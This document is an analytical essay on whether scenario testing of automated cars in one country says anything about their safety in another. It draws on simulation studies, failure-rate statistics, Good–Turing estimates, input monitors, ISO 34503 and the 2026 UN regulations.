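An experiment in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) suggests that much of the difficulty of driving in a new country may come from features that test taxonomies already cover. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues trained a simulated driver to imitate people in Boston and then put it in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its goal in only 42 percent of the nine-second scenarios. They then built a simulator from a map of Singapore, with local speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers, and let copies of the driver practise there with each other. The copies gained points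 for reaching a goal and lost points for colliding or leaving the road. After this practice, the success rate rose to around 90 percent.

| Failures in Singapore | Before practice | After practice on the local map |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Collided | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Only ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 7.7% |

(Some runs both left the road and ended in a collision, so the rows overlap.) The same kind of practice on Boston's roads helped much less in Singapore. A car trained in Singapore had similar trouble in Boston. In one run, it kept to the left and hit another car head-on.

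Any serious taxonomy includes which side of the road traffic drives on and the shape of the lanes, so most of this gap comes from testing the wrong values rather than from missing dimensions. A tester in Boston would have found many of these failures by switching the traffic to the left.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence on this point. A driver trained in the same way on recordings from Singapore succeeded in only 55 percent of scenarios, so many of the Boston driver's failures had little to do with where it was trained. The simulator also leaves out cameras and uses the same software to control every moving car, so it cannot show a driver misreading a sign, misjudging a hopping animal or wrongly expecting another driver to wait. Wang and colleagues say that a map does not capture local driving culture. Their result therefore covers only differences that a map, speed limits and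 traffic density can describe.

### Finding a fault by another route

Almost by definition, a search cannot return a failure along a dimension it does not vary, but it can still find the weakness behind such a failure.

A tester who has never thought about kangaroos might vary the slope of the road. A pedestrian standing 30 m ahead, where the road has risen by half a metre, causes the same distance error in a single camera as the hopping kangaroo in the earlier example. An engineer who fixes this error by adding stereo cameras also fixes it for kangaroos.

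This does not work when the right behaviour at home is wrong abroad. At the crossroads where local drivers ignore priority from the right, a system that correctly claims its priority will crash. Adding slope, rain or darkness to the home tests would not expose this, because at home the system is doing what it should.

A clean result at home is some evidence that a system will work in another country, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose engineers think there is a 20 percent chance that their system has a general fault, which would matter anywhere, and an independent 20 percent chance that it has a local fault, which would matter only in the new country. The chance of at least one fault is then 36 percent. The home tests catch a general fault 95 percent of the time and never catch a local one. After a clean result, the chance of a general fault drops to about 1 percent but the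 chance of a local fault is still 20 percent, so the chance of at least one fault is now about 21 percent.

The first round of tests lowered the risk from 36 to 21 percent, but a second round of the same kind, however large, can lower it only to 20 percent.

### Three thousand clean tests

The same limit appears in failure rates. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 situations at random from ordinary driving at home, and the system passes them all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance is the usual 95 percent upper bound:

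$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

Now take the system to a country where a share $u$ of situations lies outside the tested dimensions. Let $u$ be 2 percent, and assume that the other 98 percent are just like the situations at home. The tests give no information about the 2 percent, so the bound has to allow for the system failing in all of them:

$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 2\% \approx 2.1\%$$

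| Clean tests at home | Upper bound at home | Upper bound in the new country |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2.001% |

A hundred times as much testing lowers the bound for the home country by a factor of a hundred but barely changes the bound for the other country, which can never go below 2 percent.

This worst case is probably very pessimistic. A car may brake for a handcart it has never encountered because something solid is in the way. If the system fails in one in ten of the situations outside the list, the bound for the new country is about 0.3 percent. But the home tests give no reason to choose one in ten over one in two. They don't measure $u$ either, so a tester has to estimate it from local data.

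Falsification does not provide even the 0.1 percent bound, because the formula applies only to situations drawn at random, and a search picks scenarios because they look dangerous. Passing 3,000 of those may well be more impressive than passing 3,000 random ones, most of which are uneventful, but the result can't be converted into a failure rate without knowing how often such scenarios occur.

### When only the frequencies change

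A system can fail much more often abroad even if $u$ is zero. Suppose it fails in 0.1 percent of encounters with cars and 2 percent of encounters with motorcycles, and both rates stay the same abroad.

| Share of motorcycles | From cars | From motorcycles | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.095% | 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| 60% | 0.04% | 1.2% | 1.24% |

The total is about six times as high, although the system has encountered nothing new. Two-wheelers made up about 71 percent of the vehicles filmed on the main road in Chennai, so a share of 60 percent is not extreme.

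This particular system would have failed about six of the 3,000 tests at home, so its record would not have been clean. But a system could have a clean record and still handle motorcycles poorly. Only 5 percent of the tests, or 150, involve a motorcycle, and a system that fails 2 percent of such tests has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 150. The upper bound on the failure rate for motorcycles alone is therefore about 2 percent, twenty times the figure that the manufacturer would quote for the whole programme.

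A tester can fix this with little extra work. If 1,800 of the 3,000 tests involve motorcycles and the system passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate with motorcycles falls to about 0.17 percent. The tester needs a traffic count from the new country but doesn't have to add a dimension to the taxonomy.

### Roads the system remembers

These calculations also assume that the test situations are new to the system, which is often untrue. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) examined NAVSIM, a standard benchmark of recorded driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and found that 89.6 percent of its test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They re-split the recordings so that training and test places hardly overlapped, trained models on the original and new splits, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither split had used for training.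 Scores run from 0 to 100, and a scene can score 0 if the vehicle leaves the road or collides.

| Model | Trained on the original division | Trained on the geographic division | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Baseline without cameras or lidar | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Models trained on the original version had evidently learned the training locations as well as how to drive. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at places where a training drive had passed in that version, but only 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on that version also drew roads on their maps that no camera could see from the car's position.

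Poh and colleagues then removed Pittsburgh from the training data. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other cities. The baseline, which cannot recognise a place, also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Poh and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Löwens and colleagues, who had removed Pittsburgh too and found no drop for DrivoR on a benchmark that partly redraws its scenes from positions off the recorded path. The disagreement could come from the model or from the redrawn scenes, because Poh and colleagues did not run their Pittsburgh test on DrivoR. DrivoR also had the smallest loss of the three sensor-based models in the table.

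Some of what looks like a problem with foreign countries may already occur in the next town, which makes comparisons between home and abroad harder to interpret. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives results on the nuScenes dataset for a planner trained only on Boston. The planner's collision rate was 0.01 percent in Boston and 0.10, 0.45 and 0.51 percent in three districts of Singapore, or up to 51 times as high. But Poh and colleagues report that training and test places overlap by about 85 percent in the standard version of nuScenes, so the Boston figure is probably too low. The fivefold difference between two of the Singapore districts does not depend on the Boston figure.

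### Does "animal" cover a kangaroo?

Someone could reply that the broad entries in the existing lists already include the local cases. A kangaroo is an animal and an auto-rickshaw is a vehicle, so nothing is outside the lists and $u$ is close to zero.

There is decent evidence that a model trained on road scenes from one country can still describe scenes from others well in broad terms. *ScenePilot-4K* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model on driving videos from China and had it describe scenes from Europe, the United States, Japan and Korea. Its descriptions scored between 92 and 93 out of 100, compared with 93.7 for the same model trained on a worldwide mix.

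Its choice of driving action was much worse. It was right about 12 percent of the time abroad, while the model with worldwide training was right 29.5 percent of the time on its own mixed test. This gap may not be reliable, because a slightly smaller model with the same worldwide training scored 79 percent, so the measure seems to vary widely for reasons unrelated to geography. A tester who looked only at the overall scores, which average many abilities, would see no problem abroad, because the model trained in China oddly scored 67 to 70 on foreign roads, higher than the 65 for worldwide training.

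A test of a broad entry such as "animal" covers only the cases the tester includes. If every simulated animal is a walking deer, the test doesn't cover a hopping kangaroo. The label "vehicle" hid a similar gap in the Bhopal scans. A broad entry still helps a tester who already suspects a gap, because kangaroos clearly belong under "animal".

### Leaving the country out

A manufacturer can also avoid the problem by excluding the new country from its ODD. This works well for a company that operates only in its home country, and Mercedes-Benz limited Drive Pilot to the Autobahn in the same way. But a company that does this accepts the argument's conclusion, because it declines to use its home results as evidence about other countries.

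Excluding places also works better than excluding hazards. A company can exclude Australia without knowing anything about kangaroos. If it includes Australia but wants to exclude the dangerous parts, it needs terms for what is dangerous there, which its taxonomy may lack.

### Systems that learn

The most serious challenge to this argument is that some systems learn to drive from large amounts of data, not from a list of hazards, so gaps in a tester's list may have little to do with what they can handle. The argument would still hold for the tests, but these systems could be safe abroad despite the gaps.

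The best evidence for this comes from Wayve, a British company. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, its model did poorly when it first drove in the United States without any American data. It became five times better after 100 hours of local data and matched its British level after 500, though Autonomous Vehicle International describes it as only approaching that level. A model trained in both countries then had first results in Germany that were three times better than the first American ones. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that the model drove in Japan on its first day there and doubled its score on an internal measure after a month of local data.

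If each new country makes the next one easier, $u$ matters less and less. But "three times better" can't be converted into a failure rate, because the baseline is unpublished. Traffic also drives on the right in both Germany and the United States, so part of the improvement may come from having learned to drive on the right.

Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a tour in which one model drove in 90 cities on three continents in 90 days without retraining, but it gives no rate of interventions or failures. Wayve had no data from 14 percent of the cities and only sparse partner data from another 47 percent. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan (OTPP) says that the tour later passed 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, and that the training data span over 70 countries. A new city was therefore often in a country the model had already trained on, and the tour left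 out South Asia and Australia.

Some systems keep adjusting to their camera input while they drive. The Boston planner improved in all three districts of Singapore when it adjusted this way. Its collision rate fell from 0.51 to 0.47 percent in the worst district and from 0.45 to 0.25 percent in the second worst, still well above the Boston rate.

### Cars that have crossed a border

Companies' own behaviour is informative too, because they know their systems better than outsiders do. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the United States and reports more than 300 million km of experience there (Waymo, 2026). Even so, local taxi drivers have been collecting data for it in Tokyo since April 2025. In September 2026 the Tokyo cars drove themselves under the supervision of trained local crew, according to Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*. The company plans to carry the public without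 a driver in 2027, if regulators approve and its own validation is complete.

In the same month Waymo opened in four new American cities, as Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, reported. Permits explain some of the difference. Waymo's timetable had promised commercial service in London that September, but in the middle of the month it still had no permit. Regulation can't be the only reason, though, since the company lists validation separately from approval. (In October, Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026) described Waymo's service as already available in London and Tokyo, which does not fit Waymo's own account of Tokyo.)

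Uber and Wayve started a service in London in September 2026. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows an Uber driver with hands ready to take over, and Lewis (2026) confirms in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that drivers remain on board. Wayve has driven in 500 cities, but it still keeps a person in the car in London, its home city, where it knows the roads best.

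Chinese companies have gone further in the Gulf. WeRide began driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, after about four years of operating there with safety operators. This is good evidence that a system can move to another country and operate there without a driver, but it does little to show that a test record from China would have been enough, because WeRide also had years of local driving to rely on.

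### Monitors for unfamiliar input

A car might also notice for itself that it has left familiar territory. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors that compare each camera image with the images used to train the car's vision software. A foundation model first turns every image into a long list of numbers, or features. The simplest monitor averages the features of all the training images to get $\bar{f}$, then measures how closely the features $f$ of a new image point in the same direction:

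$$c = \frac{f \cdot \bar{f}}{\lVert f \rVert \, \lVert \bar{f} \rVert}$$

The score can be at most 1. If it falls below a threshold, the monitor flags the image as unfamiliar. More elaborate versions learn how common different combinations of features are in the training images.

Keser and colleagues built monitors by combining four foundation models with five ways of modelling their features. The familiar images came from Cityscapes, a German street dataset, and the unfamiliar ones included hazards lying on the road and objects added by software. The monitors were better than existing methods at identifying unfamiliar images. When the researchers discarded the flagged images, a separate model labelled the rest more accurately, so the monitors had flagged images that were likely to cause errors.

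A monitor can flag a picture of a kangaroo as unfamiliar without having an entry for kangaroos, which partly answers the claim that testing cannot reveal a dimension nobody listed. The monitor still depends somewhat on lists, because Keser and colleagues set the threshold with a few familiar and unfamiliar examples, and a developer who does the same has to decide what counts as unfamiliar.

False alarms are a practical problem. One standard measure sets the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images pass. At that setting, a car that checked ten images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Its makers could require several alarms in a row, or relax the threshold and let more unfamiliar images through. In Hyderabad, where buses and roadsides look very different from German ones, the monitor might flag almost everything. This would correctly warn the company that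 the surroundings are unfamiliar, but the car could hardly stop for every flagged image.

The monitor also checks only how a scene looks. A quiet crossroads can look ordinary in a country where drivers ignore the priority rule, and so can a headlight flash with an unfamiliar meaning. The monitor would therefore give no warning in some of the cases where the system most needs one.

### A person in the driver's seat

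The remaining reply is that nobody has to predict what is missing, because supervised driving in the new country will reveal it. According to Waymo (2023), its specialists first drive the cars by hand, then supervise while the cars drive themselves, and tell the engineers about any local peculiarities. Meanwhile, the engineers test the system in a virtual copy of the city.

The method does find local differences. In *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, told Koopman that sirens differ slightly between cities and that solid and flashing lights can mean different things. A taxonomy with an entry for emergency vehicles could easily leave out the local meaning of their lights. A remote operator can also help with unusual scenes, for instance by judging whether the person waving the car through a red light is really a police officer, but only if the car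 detects that it needs help.

The rarer a hazard is, the more local driving it takes to encounter it. Wayve drove for a little over 10,000 hours in its first 90 cities, an average of about 110 hours per city. If a hazard occurs once per 1,000 hours of driving in a city, the chance of encountering it in 110 hours is about 10 percent. After 5,000 hours, the chance is over 99 percent.

Tesla no longer has that problem in Australia and New Zealand. Information Age quotes the company as saying its cars have driven more than 160 million km there with supervised self-driving. At an average of 50 km/h, that would be 3.2 million hours, so a hazard that occurs once per 1,000 hours would have occurred about 3,200 times.

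Developers can encounter a hazard in testing without learning how the system would handle it, because a good supervising driver intervenes before anything happens. Suppose a driver brakes for a kangaroo 50 m ahead. To find out whether the system would have coped alone, an engineer replays the event in a simulator that does not model the animal's hopping. The simulated car stops in time, and the engineer records the driver's braking as unnecessary. Feeding the original camera images back into the software would preserve the hopping, but only while the car follows the path it took that day.

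## Adding local dimensions to a taxonomy

Local driving gives a company recordings and interventions, but someone still has to identify what is new in them and add it to the test list. Suppose a hypothetical truck carries steel rods that stick out 2.5 metres behind its tailgate, just above the height of a car's bonnet. An automated car that measures its distance from the tailgate and stops 2 metres behind it will have half a metre of steel over its bonnet. A taxonomy that describes trucks only as boxes of various sizes would include this truck but omit the protruding load that makes it dangerous.

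### Where to look

No single source would tell a tester everything about the rods:

| Source | What a tester could learn | What the tester still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Police crash records | Cars run into the backs of trucks | Whether rods were involved, unless the form has a code for them |
| In-depth crash investigations | Length and height of the rods, lighting, injuries | How often drivers follow such trucks safely |
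| Recorded traffic | Share of trucks with overhanging loads, gaps that other drivers leave | What happens in the rare crash |
| Insurance claims | Rough number of crashes, if someone wrote down the cause | The geometry, and anything about uninsured drivers |
| Road agencies' records | Permits and routes for long loads | Loads that travel without a permit |
| Interviews | That drivers tie a red cloth to the rods, and that nobody can see it at night | How common any of this is |
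| Intervention logs | Where this system got into trouble | What would have happened without the intervention |

India has an in-depth crash database, the Road Accident Sampling System – India (RASSI). Its investigators go to crash scenes in several parts of the country, examine the vehicles and record far more than a police report usually contains. They are much more likely than a police officer filling in a form to notice a property missing from the taxonomy. But they also fill in set fields, so they may record an unfamiliar feature only in a photograph or a note, where someone who only counts codes will not find it.

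Recorded traffic is the best source for ranges and frequencies, but short recordings miss rare features. The drone recordings from Chennai include about 88 commercial vehicles. If one in a hundred commercial vehicles carried overhanging rods, there would be a 41 percent chance that none of the 88 did.

Insurers, by contrast, see many crashes but may have little detail about each. If 100,000 customers each drive 300 hours a year, their insurer covers 30 million hours of driving. A type of crash that happens once per million hours would produce about 30 claims a year. That is enough to notice, but each may be recorded only as "hit rear of truck", so free-text descriptions are worth searching.

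Road agencies can help most with infrastructure, because they know which sign designs they have approved and which electronic signs they have bought. They may not know about signs that local councils have made themselves.

Interviews are the cheapest way to learn what drivers expect of each other. Drivers asked to name local hazards will probably leave out those that seem too ordinary to mention, so it is better to ask what surprised them when they first drove in the area, or what they would tell a visiting relative. Recent arrivals and the instructors who teach them are good people to ask. Their answers can be used as candidates for the list but not as estimates of frequency, because people remember a cow on the motorway better than the motorcycles they see every day.

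Intervention logs are the only source in the table that involves the automated system itself. They depend on when each supervising driver chooses to step in, and a log like the Queensland archive cannot show how often something happens. Drivers should also record their reasons straight away, because an engineer who reads "braked behind truck" a month later will probably conclude that the driver was nervous.

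### When to stop looking

A company could keep collecting local events indefinitely, so it needs to estimate how much it has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple way to do this during their wartime codebreaking. Suppose the company has logged 500 events in a new country, and 12 kinds of event have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen is then about 12 / 500, or 2.4 percent.

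To see why, shuffle the 500 events and look at the last one. It is new compared with the other 499 only if its kind occurs once in the whole log, which is true of 12 events out of 500. More formally, let $p_i$ be the share of all events that belong to kind $i$. After $N$ events, the chance that the next one is of an unseen kind is on average

$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^N$$

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once, $N_1$, is

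$$E[N_1] = \sum_i N p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

Dividing this by $N$ gives the first expression with the exponent lowered by one, which hardly matters when $N$ is 500. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many kinds there are.

The estimate is rough when the counts are small. If $N_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, a common approximation for the standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{N_1 + 2N_2 - N_1^2/N}}{N}$$

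With eight kinds seen twice, this is about 1 percentage point, so the log is consistent with anything from 0.3 to 4.5 percent.

Whether 2.4 percent is acceptable depends on how the company plans to operate. If the 500 events took 1,000 hours to collect, an event of an unseen kind turns up about once every 83 hours. A trained driver at the wheel can probably deal with that. A fleet of 100 driverless cars working ten hours a day would have 12 such events a day.

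The company could stop once the estimate falls below 0.5 percent, which would mean fewer than ten kinds seen exactly once in 2,000 events. It should choose the threshold and when to check in advance, because the estimate fluctuates and a company that checks daily could stop on a day when it happens to be low. Once the company has added every kind it has seen to its tests, it can also use the estimate for $u$, the untested share that testing at home cannot measure.

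The method assumes that later events will resemble the logged ones, that the events are independent, and that the log includes everything of interest. A log from the dry season provides little information about the monsoon, and twenty interventions during one religious festival are not independent. The estimate also counts a scratched bumper and a death equally, so the unseen 2.4 percent could include most of the harm.

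A more awkward assumption is that somebody can sort the events into kinds. The same 500 events might give these results (again with invented counts):

| How the analyst sorts the events | Kinds seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Broad entries, such as "animal" and "vehicle" | 2 | 0.4% |
| Entries and their movements | 12 | 2.4% |
| Entries, movements and surroundings | 60 | 12% |

None of these is the correct answer. An analyst using the old taxonomy would put the truck with the rods under "vehicle ahead has stopped", along with 90 ordinary trucks and cars, so it would never count as new. The estimate is therefore lowest where the taxonomy distinguishes local events least well, and a company could pass the stopping test because its taxonomy was poor.

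Sorting the events without the list would partly solve the problem. Two analysts, one of them local, could watch the videos and group two events together only if the same test could reproduce both with different values. A test of an ordinary truck cannot reproduce the rods at any value, so the rods would get their own group. The analysts will sometimes disagree, and those events are worth a closer look. The method will not help if neither analyst notices the rods or if the car never saves the video.

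### Writing an addition into ISO 34503

Once a tester knows about the rods, the rods need a place in the ODD vocabulary. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of ISO 34503, allows users to extend the taxonomy if its attributes do not adequately represent a particular operating environment. Whoever does so has to:

- avoid conflicts with the existing attributes
- put the new attribute in the right group and at the right level, and justify it
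- give an objective way to measure it, with a new unit if necessary

For rods that stick out behind a truck, the new attribute could go under dynamic elements, beneath trucks, as the distance in metres from the tailgate to the end of the load. Driving customs are harder to add. "Drivers are impatient" is too vague to be an attribute, but the share of drivers on the busy street who go first at a crossroads could at least be measured.

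The draft allows organisations other than manufacturers to make these additions, giving the example of a city council that writes an ODD definition as part of a procurement specification. A council that wants driverless buses could include overhanging loads in its tender, and bidders would have to address them. That may be the quickest way for local knowledge to reach a foreign engineer. The draft's annex of regional examples covers only Canada and the United States, so a council in Pune would have to work out most of its additions itself.

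An extension also lets a manufacturer exclude the hazard, for instance by limiting the ODD to traffic without overhanging loads. But the draft requires the system to perceive the values of its ODD attributes in near real time, so that it can tell when it is about to leave its ODD. A car whose sensors miss the rods cannot tell that it should stop driving because of them. Exclusion therefore helps only with hazards the car can recognise but not handle, as is sometimes the case with heavy rain.

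The draft calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, so testers need to include the rods even if the ODD excludes them.

If every country extends the list in its own way, two countries may define the same dimension differently. Suppose India measures the overhang from the tailgate, and Bangladesh measures it from the rear axle, which is 1.5 metres further forward. Both measurements are objective, and both countries have followed the draft, but the same rods overhang by 2.5 metres in India and 4 metres in Bangladesh. A manufacturer that applies one country's definition to the other's figure will build the wrong test.

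Local additions also make broad claims ambiguous, because a broad claim automatically covers only the *predefined* sub-attributes. If India later adds "with overhanging load" beneath "truck", an older claim to handle trucks doesn't obviously include it. A new claim in the same words might include it in India but not in Bangladesh, which uses a different list.

Using different names for the same hazard also scatters the evidence about it. According to the draft, ODD attributes should help people search large shared libraries of scenarios, but a search for "overhang" will not find "protruding cargo". If logs from three countries each contain one crash with rods under a different name, the combined log shows three kinds seen once each instead of one kind seen three times. This raises the Good–Turing estimate and makes the hazard look like three unrelated rare events.

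Countries should still be able to make local additions, because sharing a list does not make up for leaving out the rods. A public register would avoid most of the damage. Each country could keep its own name for a hazard, as long as it recorded the parent entry, the unit and the points to measure between.

### What national programmes changed

Countries that build their own scenario lists have mostly kept the existing terms and collected local values for them. There are some real changes, though:

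| Programme | Categories and properties | Ranges | Frame of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore (CETRAN) | A few changed, such as the treatment of motorcycles | To be filled from recorded traffic | Still based on lanes |
| Japan (SAKURA and ISO 34502) | Regrouped by what goes wrong for the car | Measured on Japanese motorways | Partly new, but still based on lanes |
| China | More detailed provisions, of an unspecified kind | Unclear | Based on the UN draft |
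| India (Bharat NCAP and driver-assistance rules) | None yet for automated driving | None yet | Unchanged |

CETRAN is a centre for testing automated vehicles at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Its scenario categories came largely from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, TNO researchers de Gelder and Op den Camp (2020) explain the method with examples from Singapore. They describe each scenario with tags arranged in trees, so a tester can select every scenario with a vehicle or only those with a particular class of vehicle.

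Many of the tags come from existing sources, including the UN's vehicle classes and OpenStreetMap's road types. De Gelder and Op den Camp also use the European definition of a vulnerable road user, but they count motorcycles as vehicles because motorcyclists ride at different speeds and in a different position on the road from cyclists and pedestrians. This change is sensible for South-East Asia, but it is not specific to the region and would be equally sensible in Italy.

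They also have a tag for swerving, which means a significant sideways movement without a complete lane change. This tag would cover the motorcycle that blocked 35 cm of a car's path without touching the lane line, which the usual cut-in scenario leaves out. But they define "sideways" relative to the lane, so on a road where everyone drifts, nearly every vehicle would get the tag. The tag also does not record how much of the car's path the motorcycle blocks.

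For lighting, a description can work better than a number. De Gelder and Op den Camp considered describing darkness in lux, the unit of illumination, but the reading can easily change by a factor of 100 to 1,000 as someone moves beneath a street light. They settled for descriptions such as the time of day and whether there is artificial lighting. These may not satisfy a strict reading of the ISO draft, which requires an objective measurement.

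A scenario can belong to several of their categories at once, unlike a crash in the American typology. This makes searching easier, but anyone using the Good–Turing estimate must first decide what counts as one kind. They also point out that a set of categories can be complete while the scenarios within each category are not. The Good–Turing estimate addresses only the categories, so a programme could record every kind of event and still have far too few recordings of motorcycles.

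Japan's SAKURA project, run by the Japan Automobile Research Institute with government funding, used recordings of motorway traffic to set ranges for test scenarios. Japanese experts also led much of the work on ISO 34502, the international standard on evaluating safety with scenarios. According to the draft of its sister standard, ISO 34502 distinguishes scenarios about perception, traffic and vehicle stability. The tester starts with how the car can fail, then looks for things on the road that could cause the failure.

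This is the closest any of these programmes comes to a new frame of reference, and it could help abroad. A tester who asks how a camera might misjudge distance might think of an object that is off the ground, even without having heard of kangaroos. However, ISO restricts the standard to limited-access highways, which leaves out markets, villages and most of the roads where people herd goats.

Its treatment of traffic also depends on lanes. The UN's older regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, includes a Japanese model of a careful driver, who recognises a cut-in once the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. On the 7-metre carriageway with four vehicles abreast, the inner motorcycle and the auto-rickshaw are each 0.40 m from the middle of their lanes before the motorcycle starts to drift, and the other two vehicles are further off, so all four would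 count as cutting in.

China told a UN working party in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the draft UN rules and adds more detailed provisions, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It is unclear from the minutes whether these provisions add new categories, such as ones for Chinese electric bicycles, or only tighten the limits on existing categories.

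Bharat NCAP, India's best-known new programme, started in 2023 and rates how well cars protect people in a crash, so it did not begin with any scenarios for automated driving. The government has also moved to require emergency braking and warnings for drowsiness and lane departure on large new vehicles. Lane departure warnings may be useful on expressways, but they are an odd first choice for roads where many drivers ignore the lanes. The Indian datasets already contain much of what a local scenario list would need, including auto-rickshaws, drivable roadsides and measured gaps. Turning this material into test requirements would be a much larger change than either programme has made so far.

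DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry, sets out a method for writing such lists in *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024). The aim, taken from European and UN work, is to cover the widest possible range of "reasonably foreseeable" situations within the ODD. How well a list does this depends on the experience of the people who write it. A kangaroo on the road is reasonably foreseeable in Canberra, but someone without local experience might not think to include it.

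### The UN rules of June 2026

The June 2026 vote produced two parallel texts. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement, under which countries write shared rules into their own law. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which countries also recognise each other's approvals.

According to the United Nations notice, parties can object to Regulation No. 185 until the end of January 2027. If no more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation then takes effect, except in countries that have objected or have said they will not apply it from that date.

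Both texts require manufacturers to provide a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global text also requires a safety management system, monitoring after the vehicles go on sale, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and this monitoring than on strict test methods and pass criteria.

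The manufacturer also has to describe the ODD. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, this description covers geographic limits, roads, weather and other road users. The account adds that the rules leave room for national legal regimes, so traffic law remains local. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the UN working party also amended the older lane-keeping regulation to clarify what applies when drivers can activate a system in several territories.

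This approach helps with local hazards because it has no official list of scenarios. A manufacturer therefore cannot pass by testing only the scenarios on a list that leaves out kangaroos. But an approval authority also has nothing to compare the manufacturer's own list with, so an official in Europe who reads a safety case for Chennai may not know that a local hazard is missing.

Countries have started to discuss how to share such knowledge. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Summary of the GRVA workshop on scenarios* (2025), a workshop in Paris in September 2025 had two main topics, national differences in traffic rules and infrastructure, and what to learn from monitoring and investigations after vehicles are in use. A year later the GRVA working party set up a task force on exchanging information relevant to scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs' *Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information* had earlier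 proposed a group that would collect building blocks for scenarios and findings from incident investigations, and deliver results within two years.

The task force could become something like the public register described above, but its proposed terms of reference are narrower. GlobalAutoRegs' *ESRI* lists what the task force may not propose, including scenarios for use in regulations and a regulatory database or catalogue. Governments' caution is understandable, because everyone could easily end up testing only for what an official catalogue lists. But under these terms, India could share a description of overhanging rods and no manufacturer would have to test for them.

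Driving customs were nearly left out of the guidance. In April 2026 WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, pointed out that an ODD does not include a definition of traffic behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes WMG's proposal to add "traffic behaviour" to a passage about traffic laws and "dynamic element types" to a phrase about new behaviours and traffic flows. The change matters at crossroads where the law gives priority to traffic from the right but local drivers don't. Two countries can have the same roads, weather, vehicles and laws but different driving customs, and a manufacturer that ignores customs would find no reason to test again.

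Approval in one country that applies Regulation No. 185 will generally count in the others, because reciprocal recognition is the purpose of the 1958 agreement. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to the receiving country, the British delegate answered that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. If a German authority approves a car, much of the scrutiny will therefore have taken place in Germany.

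The global text does not create mutual recognition, so a European approval does not carry over to the United States, China or India, which belong to the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one. Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but does not issue type approvals, and its delegate welcomed the recognition of this special position. Approval of a vehicle also does not guarantee permission to operate it. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, let member states regulate how these vehicles circulate and their safety in traffic. A recognised approval presumably keeps its ODD as well, so a car approved to drive itself only on German motorways would not be approved to do so in Bangkok.

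According to a statement quoted by UN News, the regulation prevents "fragmented national approaches" and so gives manufacturers clarity. Buyers will probably benefit too, but a country that accepts a foreign approval still needs someone to consider conditions on its own roads. The authority that granted the approval has little reason to do so unless the manufacturer's ODD includes that country.

Monitoring after release could catch some of what approval misses, depending on what the monitors measure. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of several safety indicators on SHRP2, a large collection of American driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored best, at 0.883, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. The Commission plans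 to analyse more datasets. In Chennai, where a driver can switch from following one vehicle to another within seconds or follow several at once, the software would have to identify which vehicle is ahead before it could measure the distance.
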